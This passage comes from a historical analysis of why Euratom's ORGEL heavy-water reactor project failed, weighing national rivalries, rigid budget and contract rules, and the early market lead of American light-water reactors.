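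But the German government was itself paying Siemens to design a heavy-water reactor, so it seems to have objected less to spending public money than to having a public laboratory do a company's work.

Once France and Germany were pursuing separate industrial programs, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands saw little reason to finance research that mainly French and German firms would use. The three countries began to demand a fair return, meaning contracts and sites in proportion to what they paid.

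Electricity companies, state-owned firms and the national atomic commissions had national plans too, as well as governments. *Rethinking Nuclear Integration*, a paper on Euratom, France and Italy between 1957 and 1973, uses archives to follow their strategies. It also challenges the usual description of Euratom as a failure, on the grounds that integrating the nuclear sector took far more than bringing its companies together. If so, friendlier ministers would not have been enough to create a European nuclear industry.

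### De Gaulle and Hirsch

Étienne Hirsch, a former head of France's economic planning board, became president of the Euratom Commission in early 1959. He was a federalist who wanted the Commission to have wide powers. In 1961 he offended de Gaulle by approaching the United States on his own initiative, and the two also clashed over inspections.

The Treaty made Euratom responsible for checking that nobody diverted nuclear material from its declared use. The United States had accepted Euratom's inspections of the uranium it supplied, which the Commission took as a sign that the Americans treated it as an equal. But France was now obstructing the inspectors.

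Guzzetti reproduces Hirsch's account of his conversation with de Gaulle. De Gaulle said that France would not give anyone information about its defense, and Hirsch answered that the Treaty expressly allowed the Commission to ask for it. De Gaulle remarked that he had not made the Treaty, and Hirsch replied that he hadn't either. De Gaulle accepted that the Treaty was in force, but thought circumstances had changed now that France had a large weapons program. According to Hirsch, de Gaulle asked after the meeting when Hirsch's term expired, and immediately dictated a note saying that France should not renew it.

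The governments had to agree on the Commission's members, so France could block Hirsch's reappointment even though the other five countries supported him. Late in 1961 the French prime minister, Michel Debré, offered the post to Pierre Chatenet, who had just left the interior ministry because of ill health, according to dizie.eu's *Chatenet, Pierre*. Chatenet took over in January 1962.

Guzzetti thinks the affair did lasting damage because it established that every important Council decision needed unanimity, but the Treaty already required that for research programs. Six months after Hirsch left, the Council also approved a second program with twice the budget of the first. Euratom did lose a president willing to confront a government, and by 1964 Pedini was regretting the weakness of the Community's executives.

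### The quarrel of May 1965

In May 1965, when the Council discussed the Commission's request for another 50 million u.a., the governments sent their foreign ministers instead of the ministers responsible for science, and the meeting turned into an argument about what Euratom was for.

France accused Euratom of wasting money on too many unimportant projects. It also complained that the Commission had awarded contracts and scattered the JRC's sites to satisfy national demands for a fair return, and had done too little to resist American reactor companies. Germany and Belgium agreed that there were too many projects, and joined France in proposing a shorter program of better research on ORGEL-type reactors, fast reactors and fusion.

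The alliances were different on industry. Germany attacked French-style state control and wanted companies to take the lead in a freer market. Italy and the Benelux countries wanted Euratom to help them build American reactors quickly, because these were the cheapest available, but France would not accept this.

The ministers compromised by granting only 5.5 million. They also moved 34.8 million from other projects to Ispra, for ORGEL, fast reactors and fusion. Guzzetti calls this a small national success for Italy, where Ispra is located.

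ORGEL thus came out of the crisis with more money on paper. Leny and Orlowski put its share of the second program at about 64 million u.a., up from 57 million in the original plan. Even if the governments were underfunding Euratom in 1965, they were protecting its reactor from the worst of the shortage.

Under the compromise, the Council approved spending month by month, and Euratom could not start new projects. According to Leny and Orlowski, budget talks dragged on so long that 1965, 1966 and 1967 all began with provisional monthly allowances. Edoardo Martino told the European Parliament that a political crisis was delaying the budget and that Euratom could not honor its commitments to research institutes.

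The shortage did affect ORGEL through its test reactor, ESSOR. Most supply contracts let prices rise with costs, and the extra money from 1965 had to last until the end of 1967. Costs kept rising, so the project paid its suppliers with money set aside for starting the reactor, including the wages of temporary skilled staff.

In 1967 the governments also capped Euratom's staff. Every vacant post went to the team that would operate ESSOR, and Ispra's other laboratories resented having to stop recruiting. The operating team was still not ready on time. ESSOR achieved its first chain reaction within 20 days of the date set in 1962, but then took a year longer than normal to reach full power.

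With that year, Euratom might have tested complete ORGEL channels before the Council ruled out the tests in December 1968. The year might not have been enough, because Ispra's laboratories were still preparing the channels that month.

### Five years without a program

On 1 July 1967 the executives of Euratom, the Common Market and the Coal and Steel Community merged into one Commission. Gérard (1969), in *La crise de l'Europe nucléaire*, remarks that this left the commissioners who knew about nuclear energy outnumbered by colleagues with wider economic and political duties. The second research program expired at the end of that year. The governments could not agree on a third, so they extended the old one and voted a one-year budget.

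At a Council meeting on 28 November 1968, the French research minister, Robert Galley, proposed a smaller Euratom. It would keep working on fast reactors, heavy-water reactors, high-temperature reactors, plutonium, measurement, fusion, biology and training. He thought this would need only 35 to 40 percent of the staff at Euratom's research centers. The ministers decided nothing and asked a committee of senior officials for a compromise.

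They met again on 20 December and argued into the night. After the Commission's president, Jean Rey, intervened forcefully, they agreed on a joint program of 120 million francs for 1969. Another 120 million francs would go to projects that only some governments wanted, and France took no part in these. Together the two amounts were worth about 48 million u.a., roughly half of what the second program had provided in an average year.

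The ministers gave themselves until July 1969 to adopt a new multiyear program but did not adopt one until February 1973. In the meantime, Euratom could continue existing work but not begin anything new.

This was a bad time to propose a prototype. The industrial design for ORGEL arrived less than two weeks after the ministers had struggled to agree on one year's research. Leny and Orlowski saw little hope that the same governments would quickly approve a large sum for a power station. That makes it easier to understand why the Commission decided in June 1969 not to ask them for it.

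### Competition for engineers

Euratom had to compete with the national programs for staff as well as money. It planned to increase its scientific and technical staff, including those it sent to outside projects, from 1,900 to 3,200 between 1963 and 1967. Battaglia listed the lack of first-rate scientists with a European outlook among the reasons Euratom had failed.

According to Gérard, Euratom's supporters accused some governments of not sending enough good researchers and engineers to the joint centers. He gives no names or numbers, and the shortage could have arisen without a deliberate policy, because many engineers already preferred the safer careers in national laboratories and each budget dispute gave them another reason to prefer them.

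The shortage of engineers also affected countries that did not have to share theirs with a joint laboratory. In 1967 the United States gave up a reactor project very similar to ORGEL. Leny and Orlowski say the main reason was the budget, but add that the boom in orders for light-water reactors had left too few qualified engineers.

### What the Six were spending

A 1968 Commission White Paper is the best evidence that Western Europe could have afforded a joint reactor. Communauté européenne's *Resolving the Euratom crisis* (1968), published in a Community bulletin, gives the White Paper's main figures. The Six were spending about $800 million of public money a year on civil nuclear research and development, almost as much as the United States and a larger share of national income.

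Less than 12 percent of the Six's nuclear spending went through Euratom. Euratom received $650 million for research over its first ten years, about what the Six spent on their national programs in 1967 alone.

The Commission blamed poor coordination for the low return on this money. The Community and the United States each had about 2,300 megawatts of nuclear capacity in operation. But the Community had only some 20 stations under construction or on order, with a capacity of 6,000 megawatts, while the United States had more than a hundred, with about 60,000 megawatts.

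This comparison cannot show how much of the gap came from dispersion, because the Americans had other advantages, including a reactor type that utilities were already buying in large numbers. But the comparison makes it hard to argue that Western Europe as a whole was spending too little.

The White Paper also reported that coordination had worked well in fusion and biology but been disappointing in fields closer to industrial use. This fits the view that national interests were to blame, because several governments had companies that hoped to sell reactors, while none had a fusion industry to protect.

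### What ORGEL cost

Euratom kept no accounts showing the exact cost of ORGEL. Leny and Orlowski start from the 83 million u.a. budgeted for it, of which 45 million was for ESSOR, 5 million for the low-power reactor ECO and 33 million for research. They add about 60 million for the Commission's own staff, who worked an estimated 4,000 person-years on it. The total is about 143 million, and they consider 150 million the upper limit.

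They compare this with several other projects. One is Britain's advanced gas-cooled reactor (AGR), the successor to its gas-graphite type, and three are national efforts to develop fast reactors:

| Project | Cost, million u.a. | Period | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORGEL | 143–150 | 1959–1969 | Research, staff, ESSOR and ECO; no prototype |
| British AGR | About 300 | Not given | Development and short-term improvements; excludes more advanced versions |
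| German fast reactors | About 75 | 1960–1967 | Excludes a demonstration reactor and shielded laboratories |
| British fast reactors | About 200 | To the end of 1968 | Excludes the first exploratory phase |
| French fast reactors | Nearly 200 | To the end of 1969 | Excludes Phénix, the demonstration reactor |

Leny and Orlowski warn that such figures are hard to compare, because only some include part of the cost of equipping a research center. ORGEL's budget, for example, paid for much of the equipment in Ispra's laboratories. Exchange rates also affect the comparison, since the AGR's £110 million was worth only about 265 million u.a. after Britain devalued the pound in 1967.

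Even so, ORGEL was not poorly funded by the standards of the time. It cost about twice as much as the German fast-reactor work, but the German figure leaves out facilities comparable to ESSOR and ECO, and excluding those two from ORGEL's cost removes much of the difference. ORGEL cost about three quarters as much as the British or French fast-reactor work, and half as much as the AGR, which British utilities were by then ordering for several stations. Dragon, a high-temperature reactor that Euratom helped finance in Britain, cost less than ORGEL.

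The French and German fast-reactor projects were also partly Euratom projects, supported through contracts of association. Euratom's second program set aside more money for fast reactors than for ORGEL. Euratom was therefore helping to pay for the duplication that Battaglia complained about.

ORGEL lacked the money for a power station. Jules Guéron, Euratom's research director, estimated that bringing a completely new reactor from the first experiments to full operation would cost at least 400 million u.a. He was arguing against starting another project, but the figure gives a rough idea of what ORGEL would have needed.

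If he was right, about 250 million was still missing in 1969. Spread over five years, that would have been 50 million a year, more than half of Euratom's average research budget under the second program but only about 6 percent of what the Six were spending on civil nuclear research. The six governments could have afforded the reactor if enough of them had wanted it, even though Euratom could not have built it on its own budget.

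### How the governments treated ORGEL

France had the largest national program, but it did not try to end ORGEL. Leny and Orlowski write that the French approved of the project in 1959 because the CEA had already explored some aspects of it. France included ORGEL in the shorter program it proposed in 1965, and Galley's plan of November 1968 named ORGEL among the work that should continue.

But France did block help that might have been valuable. In September 1964 Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, visited Brussels and proposed that ORGEL and the similar American project work together, acknowledging that ORGEL was ahead. The governments argued over a draft agreement for 22 months, until the Americans dropped their project in March 1967. Guzzetti attributes the failure to France, which did not want to give American competitors access to the heavy-water technology in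 which Europe led.

Other governments lost interest for different reasons. Germany supported ORGEL-type reactors in the joint proposal of May 1965 but grew more reluctant in the following years, according to Leny and Orlowski. Italy turned to its own design, Cirene, and Belgium officially declared that it had no interest in heavy-water reactors. Any one of these governments could have vetoed the prototype.

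By the end of the 1960s, engineers in the Six were working on four kinds of heavy-water reactor, including ORGEL. Leny and Orlowski think that if the countries had coordinated this work in time, they could have brought more designs to the prototype stage for the same money and then chosen among them based on experience.

Leny and Orlowski give research on heavy-water reactor physics as one example of duplication. Euratom built ECO partly to bring the Community's work in this field together in one place, and they think the older facilities should then have closed or divided up the work. Instead, the CEA kept using its own reactor, Aquilon, and began building a new one in 1964. In 1967 it sold Aquilon to the Italian nuclear committee, which used it to set up another center for the same kind of research. But the French had some reason not to wait for ECO, which was due to be ready in November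 1963 and did not start up until December 1965.

Better coordination might not have helped ORGEL itself. Leny and Orlowski believe that heavy-water reactors could have had a different future if the members had united around a single design in 1959. But the members might have picked the French or the German design, and then Euratom would never have started ORGEL. Euratom chose ORGEL because of the same national programs that limited its funding.

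An American review of 1968 reversed cause and effect. According to Resources, Euratom's decline had led European countries to pay more attention to national technology and to look for partners elsewhere. That decline cannot explain the main French and German programs, which were under way before Euratom had succeeded or failed at anything.

The view fits some later decisions better. In November 1968 it emerged that West Germany and the Netherlands had agreed with Britain, which was not a member of Euratom, to develop a new method of enriching uranium. At the same time, Italian and French planners were considering enrichment plants of a different type. Gérard thought this was about the clearest proof possible that cooperation between fully sovereign governments was not enough. But by then Euratom had gone almost a year without a long-term program and had nothing comparable to offer its members.

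## The view that Euratom's own rules and organization caused the failure

ORGEL's director, Leny, blamed much of its failure on the procedures he had to work under. In the main part of Leny and Orlowski's 1971 history, which he wrote, he argued that Euratom could have exploited the reactor's potential only by developing it very quickly. He concluded that the procedure for adopting research programs, set out in Article 7 of the Treaty, did not suit a large project "where time and efficiency are all-important" and was highly likely to halt one.

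Leny directed the failed reactor project, so he had an obvious reason to blame the people who controlled his budget. Guéron, Euratom's research director, had insisted that the history be written, and he admits in its foreword that his praise for it comes from having worked alongside its authors for ten years. But Leny gives dates for nearly every step, and the head of Euratom's financial control, who defended the budget rules, described them much as Leny did.

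### Three years to decide on ESSOR

Most of Leny's evidence concerns ESSOR, the test reactor at Ispra. By the spring of 1960 the project team was urging the Commission to develop test equipment as fast as possible. Its engineers visited all the nuclear design firms in the Community and found nine interested. They finished the specifications on 20 September 1960 and sent them out five weeks later. Eight firms made offers, and two or three of them clearly had more experience than the rest.

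ESSOR was the only big construction job in the Commission's program, and the Commission wanted companies from more than one country to share the work. So it invited the firms to form consortia instead of picking one firm. Two consortia had formed by January 1961, and three firms stayed outside them. The Commission paid each consortium for a preliminary design, and both delivered workable ones on 20 May. In July it chose the design by GAAA of France and Interatom of Germany.

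The Commission still did not decide to build ESSOR, because test circuits at Mol or Petten and a small complete reactor both had supporters. It ordered a more detailed design of ESSOR in October 1961, while a Belgian firm, SERAI, designed a test circuit for Mol. Early in 1962 a committee of experts from the six countries met twice to compare the options and unanimously recommended ESSOR. The Commission nevertheless included both ESSOR and the Mol circuit in its proposal for the second five-year program. A last-minute cut of 10 million u.a. in ORGEL's share then forced it to drop the circuit. The Council approved the program in July 1962, and after talks that lasted the rest of the summer, the Commission decided on 10 October to build ESSOR.

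Canada's state-owned atomic energy company made a similar choice in six weeks. It gave up its plan for a complete organic-cooled reactor on 22 September 1961, decided on 3 November to build a test reactor instead, and had it in service four years later. Euratom took six years and eight months to bring ESSOR from decision to full power. The comparison is a little unfair to Euratom, because the Canadians had been studying the abandoned design since about the end of 1956 and already had a working organization.

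Some of the time before October 1962 was also useful. Leny accepts that the first year of studies may have been necessary for the idea to mature. The team kept uranium metal as its main fuel until 1962, so in 1961 it could not yet have said exactly what it wanted to test.

### Building in equal yearly installments

The Commission hired the GAAA-Interatom group, now joined by the Italian company Montecatini (later Montedison), as industrial architect for the construction. An industrial architect designs the plant and coordinates the work, while the client signs the main contracts. The Commission preferred this to a single main contractor because it wanted to choose the suppliers itself. It then took eight months to decide how to divide the contracts for the control systems, despite several warnings from the architect. The technical and legal work of awarding those contracts could not begin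 until the Commission had decided.

Builders poured the first concrete for ESSOR in the summer of 1963. By then the Council's budget experts had ruled that Euratom should spend about a fifth of the second program's money each year, so that it would not run out early. They gradually extended this rule to every budget heading and even to single items. This made no sense for a reactor, because the client signs most of the contracts in the year after the decision to build and few after that. ESSOR cost 45 million u.a., so equal installments would have come to 9 million a year. Euratom's lawyers and accountants had to find a way to commit the money for a contract in fractions, which Leny says wasted time and helped nobody.

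ESSOR was also short of staff. When the Commission decided to build the reactor, it did not provide for the people who would run it. A few operators started work in 1964, but the presence of the contractors' employees hid the shortage until the first chain reaction in March 1967, when Euratom had to take over. That year the governments capped Euratom's staff. Some governments suggested lending ESSOR people from Ispra's other services, but others opposed this.

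Leny estimates that Euratom lost at least three years simply in overcoming resistance of various kinds:

| Stage of ESSOR | Dates | Time taken | Time lost, by Leny's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies and decision | October 1959 to October 1962 | 3 years | 1 year |
| Construction up to the first chain reaction | October 1962 to March 1967 | 4 years 5 months | 1 year |
| Start-up to full power | March 1967 to June 1969 | 2 years 3 months | 1 year |

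Leny's claim that construction lost a year is hard to reconcile with his account that the first chain reaction came almost exactly on schedule. He credits PERT, an American planning method that shows which tasks hold up which others, with absorbing most of the administrative delays. If ESSOR kept to its schedule, the lost year must have been in the schedule from the beginning, and his figure is an estimate of how much faster an organization with fewer administrative burdens could have built the reactor.

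Some evidence from the time supports this view. *Euratom's Joint Research Centre is working on plans* (Vichney, 1961) reported that Ispra's staff hoped for a decision by the autumn of 1962 and thought ESSOR could then start up in 1965. They got the decision on time, but the reactor did not start up until about 1967.

### Why the budget was so rigid

Georges Gojat, head of Euratom's financial control, explained and defended the rules at a conference in Aix-en-Provence in December 1967. His paper was published in *Les cadres juridiques de la coopération internationale en matière scientifique* (Commission des Communautés européennes, 1970).

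The Council had to approve a program unanimously, but it could pass the yearly research budget with 67 of 100 votes. Each government's votes roughly matched its share of the budget, so neither France nor Germany could block the budget alone, though either could with Belgium or the Netherlands. In practice, as Guzzetti notes, France insisted on a veto.

The second program had a separate spending ceiling for each of its 18 headings, and only a unanimous vote could change one. Gojat thought it excessive that all six governments had to agree to move a hundredth or a two-hundredth of a heading's money to another heading that needed it. The Commission could transfer money more freely within a heading, but Leny points out that the Council defined the headings.

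The Treaty allowed the Council to authorize contracts for several years at once, as the French government did for its own long projects, but Euratom's financial regulation divided these authorizations into yearly installments. According to Gojat, the main purpose was to slow spending, because officials feared that a rush of contracts in the first year would use up the money before the program ended.

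His figures suggest that the fear was exaggerated in ESSOR's case. In 1963, when ESSOR needed to spend more than an even yearly share of its budget, Euratom committed only 69 million u.a. across the whole second program. An even fifth of the program's five-year total would have been about 92 million.

National atomic agencies had more freedom. The French and British governments gave theirs money in large blocks, and the British Authority could start a building project of up to £100,000 without asking the Treasury, unless it was unusual or controversial. Gojat did not think Euratom could copy this. A single government and its finance ministry could supervise a national agency closely while leaving it free to move money around. Six governments could not supervise a common agency that way, so they used the budget itself to control it. He thought people had sometimes wrongly blamed the resulting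 difficulties on the Community's institutions.

He also argued that a binding program protected research. Once six governments had agreed on one, no single government could reopen it, and without one they would be negotiating constantly. The years without a program after 1967 support his argument. But a program did not protect ORGEL completely, because the ministers could still delay the yearly budget.

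### Fair return

Contracts were also slow because governments wanted a share of them. Guzzetti traces this demand to a loss of trust. In the Common Market's early days, a government would make a concession because it believed the others would eventually make one in return. Under de Gaulle's influence, governments began to demand something in return at once. In the Common Market, they could trade benefits for French farming against benefits for German industry. Euratom dealt only with nuclear energy, so it could not offer benefits in another field to a country that gained little from its research.

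Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands had reason to complain that they were paying for research that mainly French and German firms would use. The French replied that they already had their lead before Euratom existed. They thought the smaller countries could fairly expect knowledge from Euratom, but that contracts should go to whoever had the most experience.

By 1961, according to Leny and Orlowski, Euratom had to satisfy the demand for a fair return within each project as well as across its whole budget. This is much harder, because a large budget can balance a laboratory in one country against a fusion contract in another, while a single reactor needs particular things from particular firms. If Euratom had applied the principle strictly to ESSOR's 45 million u.a., Belgium would have been due about 4.5 million in contracts and Luxembourg 90,000.

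No one seems to have gone that far, but the work on ORGEL's large facilities was widely spread. French, German and Italian companies designed ESSOR, and a Belgian firm studied the alternative at Mol. When the Commission ordered ECO, the low-power physics reactor, it invited offers only from the three firms that were outside the ESSOR consortia, and the Dutch company Neratoom won.

A new procedure in July 1962 made awarding contracts extremely slow. From 1964 the budget also had separate lines for research at Ispra and research under contract, so the project's managers could no longer shift money to whichever would do a job better. The contract line shrank each year until nothing was left. Leny complains that nobody paid enough attention to the technical side throughout.

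Euratom risked worse results by spreading work among firms, as its pressure tubes show. It had let one firm, Montedison, spend about six years learning to make long tubes of sintered aluminum powder. In 1964 Euratom asked several other European tube makers to produce ten each as a trial, and all of them did worse. Orlowski, who wrote this part of the history, took this as evidence that such work needs a specialized firm that keeps at it for years.

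In a paper in the same Commission des Communautés européennes volume, Guéron and René Foch objected more broadly that fair return encouraged all six countries to develop the same industry, whereas a common market was supposed to let each specialize. They wrote that Euratom had too often distributed money for political reasons in ways that made no technical sense, and that at other times it had followed technical advice and the governments had found the result unacceptable. They proposed combining several advanced industries in one program, so that a country that lost out in one industry could gain in another.

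### Why the research center had four sites

CVCE's *The causes of the failure* also blames fair return for the division of the Joint Research Centre among four countries. But *Nuclear Settlers in a European Land?* (Gerlini, 2024) shows from the Community's archives that the division began before the demands Leny describes.

In April 1958 Guéron proposed taking over an existing national laboratory, and he later warned the Commission against a center that was too diffuse. That June the Commission began to consider a network of smaller centers. Over the summer the governments put forward sites with conditions. Germany wanted a laboratory for plutonium and similar elements, and the Netherlands offered to host a high-flux reactor. Belgium was content with a minor center because it mainly wanted the Community's headquarters.

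Guéron himself preferred Grenoble, but Francis Perrin, the high commissioner of France's atomic energy commission, broke off talks about it in early 1959. The German authorities then refused to hand over the whole of Karlsruhe, which they were still struggling to turn into a national center. That left Ispra, which Enrico Medi, the Italian member of the Commission, had proposed. Medi also planned to put the nuclear measurements office there, but his Belgian colleague, Paul de Groote, asked for it to go to Mol, and it went to Geel, near Mol.

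The Treaty required only a joint center, which the Commission was free to build from scratch. France and Germany kept their best laboratories, and the commissioners, who were supposed to act independently of their governments, gave several countries a share of what remained. This may have been an instance of fair return, before anyone had made it a principle.

### A reactor that had to give a laboratory something to do

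On 28 April 1959 Euratom's Scientific and Technical Committee agreed to the transfer of Ispra. At the same meeting, the Commission consulted the committee on the research program that would lead to the ORGEL reactor, so the reactor and the laboratory were linked from the start. In June the Commission wrote to the Council that the reactor program had to be at the center of its most important research.

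Leny thought this was a mistake. He would have organized the project solely to get a reactor as quickly as possible, using the best laboratories and firms anywhere in the Community, though he admitted in a footnote that even these were not yet capable of this. Instead, ORGEL had to justify the existence of the new center at Ispra, which was expected to devote its best efforts to the project in return.

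The budget of the ORGEL reactor project largely paid for fitting out Ispra's laboratories in 1961 and 1962. But the laboratories were slow to start work, and in December 1961 the project's metallurgists were still in temporary quarters 60 kilometers away. Some laboratories wanted to specialize in ORGEL, while others preferred more general research. Even at the project's peak, most of Ispra's staff worked on other things.

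There were still good reasons for the arrangement. Vichney thought that scientists from so many countries probably needed one well-defined task to hold them together. The engineers he met were not discouraged by the possibility that Euratom might abandon ORGEL, because they would still have trained a team that could work on something else. That attitude was sensible for people building a research center, but it would have worried a company considering buying the reactor.

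The link with Ispra may also have protected ORGEL in 1965, when the ministers took money from other projects.

### ECO, a reactor the project did not need

ECO is the clearest example of how the center hurt the project. Leny and Orlowski write that it was not an essential part of ORGEL. In 1960 France, Canada, Sweden and the United States already had low-power reactors for studying how neutrons behave in heavy water. Euratom could have paid their owners to run the few measurements it needed, as it did at first with the French reactor Aquilon in March 1960 and June 1961.

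But Ispra needed major equipment, and Euratom could justify another such reactor only if it did things the others could not. The designers therefore made ECO complicated. Most such reactors held the fuel in a very simple frame, but ECO had a mechanism that changed the fuel's spacing automatically. It could also heat its heavy water, and it had space underneath for a particle accelerator. It had thick shielding so that researchers could study used fuel containing plutonium.

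Neratoom's contract came into force on 15 December 1961 and allowed 22.5 months for the work. The firm doing the civil engineering fell behind, and then Neratoom ran into technical difficulties. After 40 months the reactor was still unfinished. Euratom took it over in May 1965 and needed nearly seven more months to finish it and start it up.

By then it was too late for ECO to become the Community's common center for this research. Its measurements were useful, but they mostly showed that the formulas from the French experiments had been good enough for design work. Orlowski concludes that a project to develop one particular reactor could not justify an investment like ECO.

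The delay may have done ORGEL little harm. The seven tonnes of uranium carbide for the physics experiments did not arrive until 1964, so ECO could not have tested the project's chosen fuel before then, even if it had been ready on time. The Council had nothing to do with the delay. The Commission had left everything to one contractor, the opposite of what it did with ESSOR, and the work still ran late.

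### The late arrival of industry

Companies worked on ORGEL from early on as paid suppliers to Euratom, making the tubes and fuel and designing the test reactor. None had to risk its own money on whether anyone would buy an ORGEL power station, and the electricity companies that might have bought one had almost no part in the project.

This followed from how Euratom defined its task. In early 1960 it described ORGEL as all the studies "preliminary to the construction" of a prototype, which left open who would build the prototype and who would pay for it. Vichney reported that Euratom aimed to give European companies specifications they could use without paying for the research. This plan assumed that the companies would want a design they had not helped to choose.

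Euratom did not present the whole ORGEL project to industry and the electricity companies until October 1965, six years after it began. For four days at Ispra, delegates from the six countries heard about the results and toured the laboratories. The meeting was partly meant to answer the governments' complaint that the Commission told them too little about its work, although it had sent many reports to the people they had nominated. Guzzetti points out that the nuclear companies had made their basic investment decisions years before. They would have changed those decisions only for a reactor that was obviously cheaper to run, and Euratom could not show that ORGEL was.

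The following month the Commission began planning the competition for a prototype design. Leny writes that electricity companies wanted guarantees that no new type of reactor could offer, though this was less clear then than it later became. A chemical company that made organic liquids had even shown interest in an ORGEL station that would supply it with steam and electricity. But only the group that had designed ESSOR entered the competition.

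Leny concluded that a joint project has to give industry a proper role from the start, including a structure and a source of finance. He wrote that states may like the idea of sharing the cost of a large prototype, but somebody then has to sell the reactor in a market.

It is less certain that Euratom could have brought industry in much earlier, given the German objections to public reactor development and Siemens's work on a rival heavy-water design. The companies with the most to contribute therefore had little reason to help a competing design, whatever role Euratom offered them.

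### Rules, governments and the Commission

Article 7 explains less of the evidence than Leny suggests. It did not require 18 binding ceilings, or even a figure for each program heading. The first program had fewer ceilings, and they were only indicative. The yearly installments came from a regulation, and the Council itself made the staff limit binding when it adopted the second program. Gojat thought the Community could make the system much more flexible without changing the Treaty, and in 1965 the Council created a reserve of about 3 million u.a. that it could use by majority vote.

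The governments thus largely chose this rigidity. Much of Leny's evidence therefore fits better with the view that national governments were to blame, but it does not show that they meant to hold ORGEL back, because budget officials who worry about overspending behave in much the same way at home.

The Commission caused other delays. It asked for consortia, ordered another round of studies in 1961, spent eight months dividing up the control systems and left ESSOR without operators, though no treaty article or government's vote required it to do any of this. It also took five months to send even a provisional answer to the American offer of cooperation in 1964. It may have been trying to avoid trouble with governments that cared about who got the contracts. But a new institution with no experience of building reactors could have been just as slow without that pressure.

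Responsibility for the problems shifted over time from the Commission toward the governments. Most of the delay before October 1962 arose within the Commission and among its advisers, since the Council's main part was to approve the second program that July. During construction, the Commission's way of awarding contracts and the Council's budget rules both caused delays. After March 1967 the governments were mainly responsible, because of the staff limit and the shortage of money. In December 1968 they also ruled out the tests for which Euratom had built the reactor.

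Leny seems to have recognized that better procedures would not have been enough. He ended his account by writing that a Community project also needs a strong common will to succeed, which depends on how clearly its members see the need for it.

He was sure the delays were fatal. Without the three lost years, ESSOR would have reached full power in mid-1966. The engineers at Ispra had told Vichney that testing a channel would take about two and a half years, so they could have had results by the end of 1968, just when the companies delivered their prototype design and asked for these tests. But the team might not have been ready to use the reactor that early, because it did not replace the weak aluminum pressure tubes until 1967 and 1968. The first tests in 1966 would probably have been of tubes the team was about to abandon.

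## The view that ORGEL would have lost to light-water reactors in any hands

Even if Euratom had finished ESSOR on time and found the money for a prototype, it would still have needed buyers for the reactor. By October 1969, according to Leny and Orlowski, power companies around the world had built, begun or ordered about 82,000 megawatts of light-water capacity. Pressurized-water reactors made up 48,000 of this, and boiling-water reactors, in which the cooling water itself turns to steam for the turbine, made up the other 34,000. Canada's CANDU, the only heavy-water design with a large market, had 6,000 megawatts, and ORGEL had none.

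On this view, the market settled on American reactors in the mid-1960s, and nearly every other design failed, including several on which a single government had spent far more than Euratom spent on ORGEL. Quarrels in the Council and slow contracts affected the timing of ORGEL's defeat more than the outcome.

Leny's estimate that Euratom wasted three years allows a rough check of whether ORGEL could have succeeded without the delay. If the whole project had run three years earlier, the industrial design would have arrived at the end of 1965. ESSOR took more than four years to build, so a 250 MWe station would probably not have been running before 1970. By then the utilities had placed all the light-water orders in the 1969 total, and they would not have waited for the results of one prototype.

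### How light water got ahead

The American light-water reactor grew largely out of the US Navy's submarine program, according to a comparison of reactor programs from NREL, an American energy laboratory. The Navy needed a compact reactor and paid for much of the early engineering. Westinghouse and General Electric therefore had experienced staff and suppliers when electricity companies became interested.

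In December 1963 General Electric agreed to build a large nuclear station at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, for a fixed price low enough to compete with coal, and to bear any overrun. General Electric and Westinghouse sold about a dozen stations on such terms and lost a great deal of money, but the sales persuaded other utilities that nuclear power had become an ordinary commercial purchase.

The American government also made the fuel cheap. It already had enrichment plants, built for weapons, and it leased enriched uranium to power companies for less than the normal rate of interest. This saved them money because fuel sits in a reactor for years, and a company that had to buy it would pay interest the whole time. High interest rates also favored light-water stations, which cost less to build than natural-uranium ones. According to Resources, the government wanted low fuel prices partly to discourage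 other countries from building enrichment plants that could be used to make weapons.

Economists have a theory of how a head start like this can become permanent, which Cowan (1990) applied to light water in *Nuclear Power Reactors*. Some technologies have "dynamic increasing returns", meaning that they become more attractive as more people adopt them. Manufacturers learn from each plant they build, and the next customer has more evidence to go on. This gives buyers a reason to keep choosing a design that got ahead early, and that design can take over the market even if another would have been better with the same development. Cowan traces light water's lead mainly to its early adoption and heavy development by the Navy.

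Suppose each doubling of a design's total capacity cuts the cost of the next plant by 10 percent. Going from CANDU's 6,000 megawatts to light water's 82,000 takes almost four doublings, so a light-water plant would cost about a third less than a CANDU plant (0.9^3.8 ≈ 0.67), even if the two designs had started out at the same cost.

The 10 percent is only an illustration, and actual costs were worse. Many of the American stations ordered in the late 1960s cost far more than estimated. But the utilities had to choose before they knew that, and they could at least look at light-water stations already running, while a company considering ORGEL would have had to rely on calculations.

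Leny and Orlowski write that ORGEL would have had to sell enough units to repay its development costs while competing with reactors that were "moving targets", since their manufacturers kept improving them.

ORGEL, which was cooled by an organic liquid, was at a disadvantage compared with some other heavy-water designs. Those cooled by ordinary or heavy water could benefit from industry's work on light-water stations. Leny and Orlowski thought that reactors cooled by organic liquids or hot gas could expect no such help.

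But a lead in completed plants did not guarantee success. At the end of 1968, by Resources' count, Western Europe had 62 percent of the world's 11,200 megawatts of nuclear capacity, and Britain had 60 percent of the European share, or about 4,200 megawatts, nearly all of it gas-graphite. Gas-cooled reactors had looked likely to dominate in the first years of civilian nuclear power, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*, but Britain's early adoption did not lead the rest of the world to choose its designs.

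Light-water reactors overtook them through new orders. The United States accounted for two thirds of the 45,000 megawatts then under construction worldwide. The number of plants already built was only part of its advantage. It also had a very large home market, two big manufacturers willing to sell at a loss, and cheap fuel.

It is also hard to prove that light water was the worse technology. In *Development of the heavy-water organic-cooled reactor*, a report on the American version of ORGEL, Trilling (1967) calculated that heavy-water reactors could get one and a half to two times as much power from the same uranium ore. This would have been valuable if uranium had been scarce, but while it was cheap, a utility had little reason to pay more for a station that saved ore.

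If light water won because of its head start, a rival with enough early orders might have kept a share of the market. If it won because it was cheaper to build, a rival would have needed buyers willing to pay more. Euratom could not place either kind of order because it did not buy power stations.

### American engineers try organic cooling

The United States tried organic-cooled reactors twice, and its Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) did not need six governments to agree on a program or share out the contracts.

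The first American reactors of this type used an organic liquid as both moderator and coolant, so they needed enriched fuel. The AEC and a California company, Atomics International, shared the cost of a small experimental reactor in Idaho, which started up in 1957. Idaho National Laboratory's *Science in the Desert* puts its cost at only $1.8 million. The town of Piqua, Ohio, ordered a reactor of the same type for its electricity supply, and Atomics International offered a 150 MWe station to a group of German power companies.

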